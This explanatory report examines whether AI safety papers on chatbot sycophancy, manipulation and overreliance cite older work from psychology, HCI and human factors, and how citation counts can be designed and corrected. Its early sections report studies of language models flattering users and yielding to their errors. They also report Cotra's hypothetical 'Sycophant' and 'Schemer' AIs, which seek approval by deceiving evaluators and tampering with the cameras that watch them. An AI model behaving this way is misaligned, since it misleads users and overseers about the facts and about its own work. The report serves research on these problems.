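# Do AI safety papers on sycophancy and manipulation cite earlier research?

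## The question and the research it concerns

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Since 2022, a growing part of the field has studied how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interact with their users. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it tends to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant. They also study *manipulation*, which means influencing a person's beliefs or choices by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. A related topic is *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when one should have checked or rejected it. Definitions of sycophancy and manipulation vary between papers.

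Psychologists, media researchers and engineers were studying closely related behaviour decades before language models existed. Readers can partly check whether the safety papers acknowledge that work by looking at their reference lists.

One example is *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), which reports a laboratory experiment in which 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave each person sincere praise, flattery (insincere praise) or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to how well they had done, but they still reported better mood, better performance and a higher opinion of the computer than people who got generic feedback. Those who received sincere praise responded much like those who received flattery. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery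 from a person. With about 14 people in each group, however, the experiment was better suited to detecting a difference from generic feedback than to showing that flattery and sincere praise work equally well.

Twenty-five years later, Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), which contained the first measurements of sycophancy in language models. The two studies share a term and a concern, but Fogg and Nass scripted the flattery themselves and measured its effect on people, while Perez and colleagues measured whether models would agree with a user's opinions without being scripted to.

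### Five earlier literatures

"Earlier literatures" here means work published before 2021 on flattery, persuasion and trust in machines. It falls into five groups, which overlap in places.

In social psychology, Edward E. Jones's book *Ingratiation* (1964) analysed how people make themselves attractive to someone who controls something they want. Jones treated compliments and agreement with the other person's opinions as the same kind of tactic, which makes the book an unusually close precursor to the work on language models. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s are also relevant. Participants judged the lengths of lines after a group of Asch's confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer, and they went along with the group in about a third of these trials. More recently, *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) describes flattery as one of the oldest and most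 common ways of managing the impression one makes, and examines what happens to leaders when others see them reward it.

Survey researchers have studied a related problem as a source of error. Lee Cronbach showed in 1942 that students who did not know the answer to a true–false question tended to choose "true". The tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says is now called *acquiescence*. *Social desirability* is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good, and Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a widely used scale for it in 1960. A language model that answers survey items after the user has stated an opinion is in the same position as a respondent who may answer to please, so the methods survey researchers developed to detect these biases could at least be considered for reuse.

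The idea that people treat computers as social actors comes from human–computer interaction (HCI) and media research. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) collects experiments that repeated studies of how people treat each other, with a machine in place of one of the people. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when they answered on another machine or on paper, though they denied being polite to it. The book also has a chapter on flattery. Later work found differences between how people respond to computers and how they respond to each other. *AI's Honey Trap* (Mishra, 2024) recalls Mishra's own 2006 experiment, which repeated a study of human feedback with a computer as the evaluator. People tend to react badly when another person praises them for an easy task, because the praise suggests low expectations,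 but Mishra's participants took the computer's praise at face value and liked it. He connects that result to the recent findings on sycophantic chatbots.

Human factors researchers, whose field developed around cockpits and control rooms, study when operators trust a machine too much or too little. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on *automation bias* in 1999. Their participants performed a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Safety researchers now call much the same behaviour overreliance, and at least one recent safety paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), cites the 1999 study.

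The last group concerns technology that people build to influence others. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) set out a programme for the field and defined persuasion as an attempt to change behaviour, feelings or thoughts. Fogg held that persuasion requires intent, which machines lack, so a computer counted as persuasive only if the people who made, distributed or adopted it meant it to change someone. The experiments behind the programme included a second 1997 study by Fogg and Nass, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, which found that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one. In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark patterns* for interfaces that trick people into choices they did not mean to make, and research on these now covers much of what safety papers call manipulation.

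### How sycophancy became a safety topic

The word "sycophant" entered AI safety separately, through Cotra's (2021) blog post *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell three kinds of applicant apart: "Saints", who want to help; "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and "Schemers", who have plans of their own. The child stands for the people who train an AI system and can judge it only by its outward behaviour. In her account, a Sycophant model pursues only human approval. One of her examples is a financial adviser that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. This meaning is much broader than flattery and covers any case in which a system learns to look good to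 its evaluators instead of doing well, including by tampering with the cameras they use to watch it.

Researchers who measured sycophancy defined it more narrowly. Perez and colleagues gave models a description of a user together with a question on politics, philosophy or language research, and checked whether the answers matched the opinions that such a user would hold. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more sycophantic, and that training on human ratings of the model's answers did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it. Wei and colleagues then extended the test to questions with a right answer. Their models nearly always rejected plainly wrong sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept the same sums when the user claimed to agree with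 them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from test questions to free-form conversation. They found sycophantic behaviour in five commercial and open assistants across four tasks, one of which was to ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. They also examined existing data on which answers people prefer, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of preference. They refer to Cotra and to Perez and colleagues for the meaning of "sycophancy". Within the safety literature, the term can therefore be traced through a few papers, from a thought experiment about hiring to a test with survey questions to a general property of chatbots. A 1997 paper, however, had already used the word about computers in its title.

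Since then the topic has grown quickly and come to cover a wider range of behaviour. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted them by the behaviour each one studied. Forty-four studied giving way to a user's factual error, the kind of sycophancy that is easiest to score. Twelve studied open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, which is what Fogg and Nass had their computer deliver. Ye and colleagues did not aim to be exhaustive, and they included only papers that used the word "sycophancy", so the review omits work that describes the same behaviour only in other terms.

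Recent research has also returned to effects on people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and also reported three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to Stanford University's summary, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), people who consulted an agreeable system about a personal conflict grew more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred that system. The preference fits what Fogg and Nass observed in 1997, though their experiment did not measure harm to a person's dealings with others.

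Research on manipulation and overreliance has developed similarly. The survey *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) groups papers on persuasion and deception with those on sycophancy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a position paper on reliance, cites human factors and human-computer interaction journals.

How much the earlier research should matter to the new work is open to dispute. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), writing from communication research in *Alignment Without Understanding*, argue that scholars have studied AI sycophancy in a "siloed" way and should connect it to what is known about flattery and ingratiation. They also give reasons why a safety researcher might set that work aside. A human flatterer wants something, usually from a superior, and may flatter unprompted and often in front of others, whereas a chatbot has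 no career to advance, and its agreement results from training and mostly follows the user's lead in private. Du and colleagues see similarities in the behaviour itself, such as excessive agreement and uncritical validation, and in the person who receives it, since people readily accept praise that supports a good opinion of themselves and may do so when it comes from a chatbot. If that is right, the earlier research is more relevant to papers about what sycophancy does to users than to papers about why models produce it.

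### What a citation count tries to separate

A citation is a reference in one publication to another, normally a short marker in the text that points to a full entry in the list at the end. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, is best known for using citations, but it can use other data. For example, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives a bibliometric overview of the safety literature by counting papers per year and weighing the terms in their titles and abstracts. That method describes what the papers are about, but one has to look at their references to learn what earlier work they built on.

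A safety paper can relate to an earlier work in four ways. It may *use* the work, so that the work's content shapes a definition, hypothesis, measure or interpretation in the paper. It may make only a *passing mention* of the work, which could be deleted without changing anything the paper defines, measures or concludes. Its authors may have known the work and left it out, for lack of space or because they thought it irrelevant. Or they may never have come across it.

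Use and passing mention both leave an entry in the reference list, and only reading the sentence around the citation distinguishes them. If a paper's authors knew an earlier work but did not cite it, the reference list looks the same as if they had never known it. Let *k* be the share of papers whose authors know an earlier work and *d* the share of those papers that cite it. A citation count measures only the product *k* × *d*. Suppose that 10% of papers cite Fogg and Nass. All the authors may have known the experiment and one team in ten cited it, or only one team in ten may have known it and all of those teams cited it. A low count therefore does not by itself show that safety researchers have rediscovered anything.

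A single paper can contain more than one of these situations. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire that people can use to rate how sycophantic a chatbot seems. They measured trust with three items from Jian and colleagues' (2000) scale for trust in automated systems. This is use in the full sense, because the old work supplies part of the instrument. For the concept of sycophancy, they drew on Cotra, Perez, Sharma, Cheng and five online dictionaries, and they say they used the dictionaries because of a "relative dearth of conceptual exploration" in the literature. Du and colleagues searched for the same concept and found a large body of research on flattery and ingratiation, and noted that communication scholars rarely use the word "sycophancy". Rehani and colleagues may have meant only the literature on language models.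 But four of the five authors work in a university psychology department, so whether researchers know the older work may not depend on whether they are psychologists or computer scientists.

### The nearest existing evidence

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often AI safety papers on sycophancy, manipulation or overreliance cite the earlier literatures. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found none. The searches did not cover the wider web, so a count may exist elsewhere. Reviews like that of Du and colleagues describe a disconnection but do not measure it. Other studies examine a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with matters such as bias and accountability.

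*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classified AI safety and AI ethics papers by how they engage with the other field. It put 95.4% of them under "disengagement", which left 163 papers that engaged in any way. Safety papers engaged somewhat more often than ethics papers in the two more integrative ways, at 2.71% against 1.36% for one and 2.14% against 1.19% for the other. Among the safety papers that do refer to ethics, the most common form of engagement accounted for only 6.7%, so these references seldom involved substantial engagement.

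*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured how many steps separate researchers in a network of authors. A path of five steps or fewer linked two safety authors in 23.6% of cases, two ethics authors in 15.0%, and a safety author and an ethics author in 16.9%. The cross-field rate is significantly lower than the average of the two within-field rates, though the difference was no longer statistically significant at seven steps. The cross-field rate is higher than the rate within ethics, which suggests that much of the gap comes from how closely safety authors are tied to each other.

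Both studies make it plausible that safety researchers mainly cite one another, but neither examined citations to psychology, HCI or human factors. The analogy is also loose because ethics and safety researchers are contemporaries who compete for attention and sometimes attack each other. Among ethics papers that refer to safety, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* classed 5.5% as "radical confrontation". A safety researcher might leave out a rival's paper on purpose, but a 1964 book on ingratiation is not a rival's work, and researchers who don't cite it probably have a more ordinary reason.

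## Choosing the papers and collecting their references

Counting how often safety papers cite the earlier literatures takes five steps. The researcher chooses the safety papers to examine (the safety sample), fixes the list of earlier works to look for (the target list), retrieves each paper's references, matches them against the target list, and estimates how often the matching is wrong. The first two steps come before retrieving the references because researchers who have already seen them can unintentionally choose papers or target works that give the answer they expect.

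### Defining the safety sample

AI safety has no official list of its papers, and no single journal or conference publishes most of them. People who study the field have sampled its papers in several ways, each of which misses different ones.

One way to choose the papers is to search by keyword. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched the commercial database Scopus for topics such as value alignment and reward hacking, and adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results were relevant. That figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed. They found no query that worked well for some topics, such as verifiability. A keyword search for "sycophancy" would also miss any paper that describes flattery in other words.

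Another way is to pick papers by hand. Social science PhD students did this for the forum post *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps co-authorship. They started from landmark papers, found more through social media, forums and Google Scholar, and checked the result against four reading lists by experts. They ended up with 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, meant to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. One reader objected that this was few, since one fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Another wanted the students to state openly that they had sampled what a few communities treat as canonical. Well-known papers may also have unusual reference lists, so a count based on them might not hold for the rest of the field. For sycophancy, the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed are a ready-made list, though it has the same limitation as a keyword search.

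A third way to choose papers is to follow citations. For the forum post *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, the author started from about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude pick out those that were clearly about AI safety. The database grew to nearly 4,000 papers. The author notes that it favors work close to the starting papers and under-represents blog posts. A more serious flaw for a study of citations is that most papers got in by citing other safety papers. A paper on chatbot flattery that cites mostly psychologists would probably be left out, which would make the field seem to cite less outside research than it does.

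For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected writing on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals people intend. Their dataset, which volunteers at StampyAI now maintain, held 707 papers from arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, and 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The data end in 2022, before most research on sycophancy, so the balance may have changed since.

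Their experience also shows how a hand-made list can mislead. They had started with a 2020 collection of arXiv papers and added papers from bibliographies, a newsletter and their own finds. In the extended collection, the number of arXiv papers fell steeply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising, and they suspected that they had missed recent papers. To find these, they trained a classifier to tell the alignment papers from other papers that the alignment papers cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that, given one paper of each kind, it would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on arXiv's main AI section and kept everything that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 papers, and the fall disappeared. The classifier will have let in some papers that are not about alignment, so the new curve is not exact either.

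### A worked example: from 102,329 papers to 6,442

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller combined keywords with a language model in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the study of distances between safety and ethics authors. They took all the papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, except the 2025 editions of two large ones, whose proceedings were not yet available. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, three cover ethics, fairness or security, and none covers human–computer interaction. This gave them 102,329 papers.

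They then wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, drawn from surveys of the two fields, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each paper's title and abstract whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

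Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41.3%, so they added the language model. In the 120 decisions they checked, the model agreed closely with two human annotators. However, the safety papers in the keyword test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so the keywords probably catch a smaller share of safety papers on topics that those surveys hardly cover.

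The keyword lists may miss some papers on sycophancy. The safety list includes "honesty", "human feedback" and "strategic manipulation", but neither list includes "sycophancy", "persuasion" or "overreliance". A paper on sycophancy would still pass if its abstract mentioned human feedback, as many do, but a paper on persuasive chatbots might not. The instructions to the language model also exclude surveys that make no new contribution. One would expect surveys to be the most likely to cite old work, so a citation count on this sample would probably be somewhat too low.

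Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. This measures who writes papers together, not what they read or cite. The two groups also overlap more than the figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because they regard it as more direct evidence of collaboration. They argue that citations are noisy, are an imperfect sign of how researchers received a work, and run in only one direction.

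Those are good reasons for a study of two living communities. For a study of older literature, citations are useful because they go one way. A 2023 paper can cite a 1964 book even though the book's author cannot have co-written the paper. *What holds AI safety together?* also considered citations but decided against them, because it found no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age and judged the meaning of a citation more ambiguous than that of a shared byline. The age problem does not arise when checking only whether a paper cites a given older work, but the ambiguity remains.

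### What happens when a sample leaves out preprints

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints for three reasons. Preprints aren't peer-reviewed, so they may not represent what the community accepts. Authors often post a paper on arXiv while it is under review at a conference, so including both versions would count it twice. And searching all of arXiv would have required following links between papers, which would have distorted a study of those links.

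This exclusion would remove a lot of AI safety work, including Cotra's blog post, which brought the word "sycophant" into the field, and every preprint on sycophancy that never reached one of the twelve conferences. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that much interesting safety work appears only as preprints, blog posts or comments on them, and thought that this makes researchers more likely to reinvent ideas. If they are right, a conference-only sample omits the papers in which rediscovery is most likely. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* added preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers, for a safety sample of 1,780 papers.

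Excluding preprints could raise or lower the citation rate. Reviewers sometimes ask authors to cite missing work, so preprints may cite less of the older literature than conference papers do, but preprints have no page limit and can discuss more of it. A conference-only sample also leaves out journals, which more clearly lowers the rate for psychology, since psychologists mostly publish in journals. The safest approach is to include conference papers, journal articles, preprints and forum posts, merge the versions of each paper, and report each type separately.

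### Fixing the target list

The target list is easier to bias than the sample because it is short. If a researcher reads the safety papers first and then lists the older works that seem important, works that the papers cite will come to mind easily, and the count will be high. A researcher who wants to show that the field ignores psychology can instead list works they noticed were missing from the papers. To avoid both biases, researchers can take the list from sources outside the sample, such as textbooks or a review like the one by Du and colleagues, and publish it before retrieving any references.

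Using one famous work to represent a whole literature can also misclassify papers. If Jones's *Ingratiation* is the only work checked for research on flattery, a paper that relies on later experiments but never cites Jones counts as ignoring the subject. The famous work is also the one that authors are most likely to cite out of habit. A better method is to list perhaps ten works for each literature, including recent reviews and less famous experiments, and record whether a paper cites any of them. The cut-off date still applies, so a list of work from before 2021 should exclude *Too Naïve to Lead*, which is about flattery but came out in 2023.

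This report uses a list because databases' field labels are an unreliable way to measure what share of a paper's references belong to psychology or human–computer interaction. A program could use the labels to check thousands of papers, but OpenAlex, a large free database of publications, places human–computer interaction under computer science. A count of references outside computer science would therefore exclude much of the research on how people respond to flattering computers, as if it belonged to the safety researchers' own field.

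OpenAlex also determines each work's field from a single main topic, which a program chooses using the title, abstract, place of publication and references. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, cite an article about the regulation of animal cruelty in China whose classification does not mention law. A study of trust in autopilots could similarly be classified under aviation. A list of named works avoids this problem but misses relevant works that nobody thought to include.

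### Retrieving the reference lists

For a few dozen papers, the best method is to open each one and read its references. For larger samples, researchers rely on databases, commonly Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which are both free. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, provides reference lists and, for many papers, the full text with the in-text citations marked. OpenAlex launched in 2022 to replace Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft had discontinued. It combines that service's data with records that publishers deposit at Crossref, an agency that registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for publications. By November 2025, OpenAlex held 271.3 million works.

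OpenAlex lists fewer references than the two main commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus. Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, compared the three on 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 that all of them contained. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these publications, about 81% as many as Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million). Much of the gap arises because the commercial databases record every reference, while OpenAlex keeps a reference only if the cited work has its own record in the database. When Culbert and colleagues counted only references to works with a record, OpenAlex did about as well as the others.

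That result is less reassuring for older literature than it looks, because Culbert and colleagues kept the comparison fair by including only references to works published from 1996 onwards. Asch's conformity experiments, Jones's book, Cronbach's paper on true–false questions and the Crowne–Marlowe scale are all older. The shared set also leaves out most preprints, because Web of Science indexes mainly journals and conference proceedings.

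OpenAlex may be especially likely to miss references to books. Borrego and Urbano describe an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex had recorded five. The missing four were three works from the US Department of Education and a monograph, although OpenAlex had records for all of them. They also found that 64% of OpenAlex records, or 173.5 million, listed no references. Some of those documents have none, but others do, including one with nine in the original.

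The evidence on Semantic Scholar is patchier. *Finding citations for PubMed* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2021) compared five free sources of citations for 30 million biomedical documents and put the coverage of Semantic Scholar's open research corpus at 23.5%. That is low, but the figure is five years old and concerns only biomedicine. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024), which is closer to AI safety, compared Semantic Scholar's lists with the actual references for a random subset of language-processing papers. Some references were missing, and others did not match the paper's text. Errors seemed rarer for large conferences and journals and more common for older papers. A sample of AI safety papers is recent, which helps, but it contains many preprints, which may have more errors.

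Technical faults can also make citations appear to be missing. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) extracted citations from the text of papers and found that Semantic Scholar's interface had sometimes returned incomplete results for requests of 200 or more papers, but not for smaller ones. In *CitationIE* (2021), Semantic Scholar's data showed zero references for seven papers that did have references. Anyone counting citations should therefore treat an empty list as missing data and check the paper itself. Otherwise, every such paper will be counted as citing no psychology.

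Blog posts need separate treatment. Most forum posts link to their sources in the text and have no reference list, so a program that looks for one will find nothing, even if the post discusses Asch at length. OpenAlex also drops references to anything it does not index, so citations to blog posts disappear. If a safety paper draws an older idea from a blog post and cites only the post, OpenAlex will show neither the post nor the earlier research.

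### Matching the entries

The next step is to decide which work each entry refers to. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022) describes a procedure for finding papers in Semantic Scholar. The researchers first searched by a standard identifier. If that failed, they searched by title, accepted a result if the two titles were more than 85% similar, and compared the rest by hand. They matched 98.63% of the papers in a large archive of language-processing research.

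Old works are harder to match than recent conference papers because many have no identifier and authors cite them in different forms. A common similarity measure divides twice the number of matching characters by the total length of both titles. If a citation leaves out the subtitle of Fogg and Nass's 1997 paper, *Silicon sycophants: the effects of computers that flatter*, the measure gives only 48%, far below the 85% threshold. Short titles such as *Ingratiation* cause false matches because other works have almost the same title. With a target list of fifty works, someone can compile the known variants of each title by hand and check authors and years as well.

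Both the earlier research and the safety papers can appear in more than one version, which can cause citations to be missed or counted twice. Borrego and Urbano found one article with two records in OpenAlex, one for the journal *Nature* with 3,729 citations and one for the medical index PubMed with 66,550. A search using only the *Nature* record would miss most of the citations, and a search using only the PubMed record would miss a few thousand. Among the safety papers, Roytburg and Miller's study exists as a 2025 preprint and in conference proceedings published in July 2026, and a program that treated these as separate papers would count its references twice.

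### References that nobody wrote or read

A reference list can also contain entries that should not be there. Borrego and Urbano describe a case in which at least 9% of the references deposited at Crossref for three journals from one publisher did not appear in the articles. Databases that rely on Crossref had copied these references.

Since language models became common writing aids, some papers have also cited works that do not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses data from the detection company GPTZero, which scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.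 *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a *Lancet* study which found that the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

A reference that matches nothing is not necessarily fabricated. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. One of the 30 had a real paper's title but the wrong authors. A program that compared only titles could falsely match a reference like that to the target list.

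Fabricated references should still have little effect on a count of older citations for now. About 1% of the NeurIPS papers had one, and few of those references are likely to name a work on the target list. Databases that omit real references distort the result far more. No check of this kind can detect a correct reference that a language model suggested and the authors never read.

### Correcting for the errors

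Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the whole procedure detects citations. *Sensitivity* is the share of papers citing a target work that the procedure marks as citing one. *Specificity* is the share of papers citing no target work that it leaves unmarked. To estimate both, someone reads the references of a random subset of papers, including papers in which the procedure found nothing, and compares the findings with the procedure's results.

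If *t* is the true share of papers that cite a target work, the procedure marks a share equal to *t* × sensitivity, plus false matches equal to (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity). Solving for *t* gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the program finds a target citation in 30% of papers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or about 33%. In a sample of 300 papers, 100 would cite a target work, and the program would find 80 of them. It would also wrongly mark 10 of the other 200, for a total of 90 papers, or 30%. The correction is small because the 10 false matches offset half of the 20 missed papers.

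Specificity matters much more when few papers cite the older work. The table gives the corrected share for three observed shares, all at a sensitivity of 0.80.

| Observed share | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 37% |
| 10% | 7% | 11% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% |

With a specificity of 0.95, false matches would make 5% of papers appear to cite earlier research even if none did. A researcher who expects a low rate should therefore check every match by hand. This is quick when there are few matches, and it brings specificity close to 1.

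The corrected figure is also only as reliable as the hand check. If the check included 50 papers that cite a target work and the program found 40 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. In the example with an observed share of 30%, this uncertainty alone means the true share could be anywhere between 30% and 40%.

Sensitivity per paper can differ from a database's coverage of references. If a paper cites two target works and the database has an independent 80% chance of recording each one, the program has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the database is missing the paper's whole reference list, the program will find neither. Sensitivity may also differ between literatures, since databases are more likely to miss books and works without identifiers than recent journal articles. Using the same correction for every literature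 could therefore exaggerate how much more safety researchers neglect the social psychology of the 1950s and 1960s than later research on automation. Each literature needs its own estimate, though for the oldest works, reading the reference lists may take less effort than estimating sensitivity.

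## Measuring how broadly and how far back papers cite

Suppose one in ten sycophancy papers cites any psychology from before 2021. Safety researchers may be overlooking psychology, or other machine learning researchers may cite it just as rarely. To tell which, one needs a *baseline*, the rate at which comparable papers cite such work.

The closest published figures come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that works with human language, where many papers on language models appear. The figures show how many fields the references in whole reference lists come from and how old those references are.

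### How many fields the references come from

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, proposed the Citation Field Diversity Index, or CFDI. To calculate it, one finds the share of references that goes to each field, squares the shares, adds them up and subtracts the total from 1:

CFDI = 1 − Σ *p*²

where *p* is the share of one field. The result is the probability that two references picked at random (allowing the same one twice) belong to different fields. It is 0 if every reference is to a single field. Wahle and colleagues used 23 fields, so the highest possible value is about 0.96.

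Suppose a paper has 50 references, with 45 to computer science, 3 to psychology and 2 to a third field. The shares are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and their squares add up to about 0.815. The index is one minus that sum, or about 0.185. A list with 30, 15 and 5 references to the same fields has an index of 0.54. The index doesn't depend on which fields are cited, so it would still be 0.185 if the three psychology references in the first list were to mathematics instead. A study of safety papers therefore needs to report the share of psychology references as well.

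Wahle and colleagues applied the index to 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, which contain about 3.1 million citations. Semantic Scholar had assigned fields to the cited works using a program that classifies them by title and abstract with 86% accuracy. According to the abstract, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record.

That headline figure seems to describe the citations NLP *receives* from other fields. For those, the body of the study reports a fall from 0.59 to 0.42 by 2010 and then to 0.31. For the references NLP papers make, the relevant ones here, it reports a fall of 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, which implies a drop from roughly 0.60 to 0.42. The average for all fields rose by 0.08 over the same period, so NLP became narrower while other fields became slightly broader.

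The study also reports an index of 0.57 for all references in NLP papers, which doesn't seem to match its breakdown by field. In that breakdown, 81.8% of references go to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics and 2.6% to psychology, which gives an index of only about 0.32. Counting every year equally might explain the higher figure, because the early years had few papers and more varied references, but the study doesn't describe such a calculation. Anyone who uses the index should state how they averaged it, because the method can change the result. If half the papers in a sample cite only computer science and half cite only psychology, the index is 0.5 for the pooled references but 0 for each paper.

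The figure for psychology is the more useful baseline. If 2.6% of its references were to psychology, an NLP paper with 50 references would cite one or two psychology works. Wahle and colleagues found that NLP's share was 5.0 percentage points below the average for the 23 fields, so that average must be about 7.6%. It is inflated because it includes psychology's references to itself. If half of psychology's references were to psychology, the average for the other 22 fields would be about 5.7%, or about 3 points above NLP's share.

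Psychology's share of the references that NLP papers make outside computer science has grown. But those outside references fell from about 46% of all NLP references in 1990 to 17% in 2020. Research on dialogue and interactive systems, the area closest to chatbots, had an index 0.11 above the NLP average in 1996 and 0.05 below it in 2018 and 2022.

These shares are only a partial guide to the earlier literatures, since none of the 23 fields is human–computer interaction, human factors or media research. The series also ends in 2022, when the first measurements of sycophancy appeared. Newer studies use other measures and do not extend it. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers papers from 2015 to 2024 and finds that researchers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision cite their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers evenly from all three. Nearly all citation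 rates between the three fields are well below the even rate. This baseline is very easy to exceed, since most papers on image recognition have little use for work on grammar. Still, if fields that share many methods cite each other this little, we should not expect much citation of social psychology.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measures diversity with Shannon entropy, which also rises as references spread over more fields. Machine learning scores about 1.9 and the other subfields about 1.5. These scores are on a different scale from the CFDI, so we cannot use them to tell whether NLP has recovered since 2022.

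### How old the references are

The age of a citation is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited work. A 2020 paper that cites one work from 2010 and one from 2000 has a mean citation age of 15 years.

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) calculated the age of the works cited by about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology. The mean was 6.0 years, with 7.2 for journal papers and 5.9 for conference papers. About 62% of the cited works had appeared in the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. Papers most often cited work from the year before, and the number of citations halved with about every four additional years of age. The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30% by 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

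Singh and colleagues also introduced a Citation Age Diversity Index to measure how widely a group of papers spreads its references over time. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. As printed, the formula uses each paper's mean citation age, which does not fit that purpose. Two papers that both have a mean age of 6 years get the maximum of 1, while two with means of 2 and 10 years get 0.67, although the second pair covers a wider range. The mean age and the share of old references are easier to interpret, and they show the same decline since 2014.

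*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* examined about 300,000 arXiv preprints from 2013 to 2022 and found that the tendency to cite recent work is not limited to NLP. The mean citation age fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years in NLP, from 9.5 to 5.9 in computer vision, from 10.9 to 7.6 in machine learning, and from 17.6 to 7.2 in arXiv's general AI section. In four other areas of computer science, it fell by only 4% on average, and in fields outside computer science it rose by 4%. The study attributes this to knowledge dating quickly in fast-moving fields, which gives researchers less reason to cite old work.

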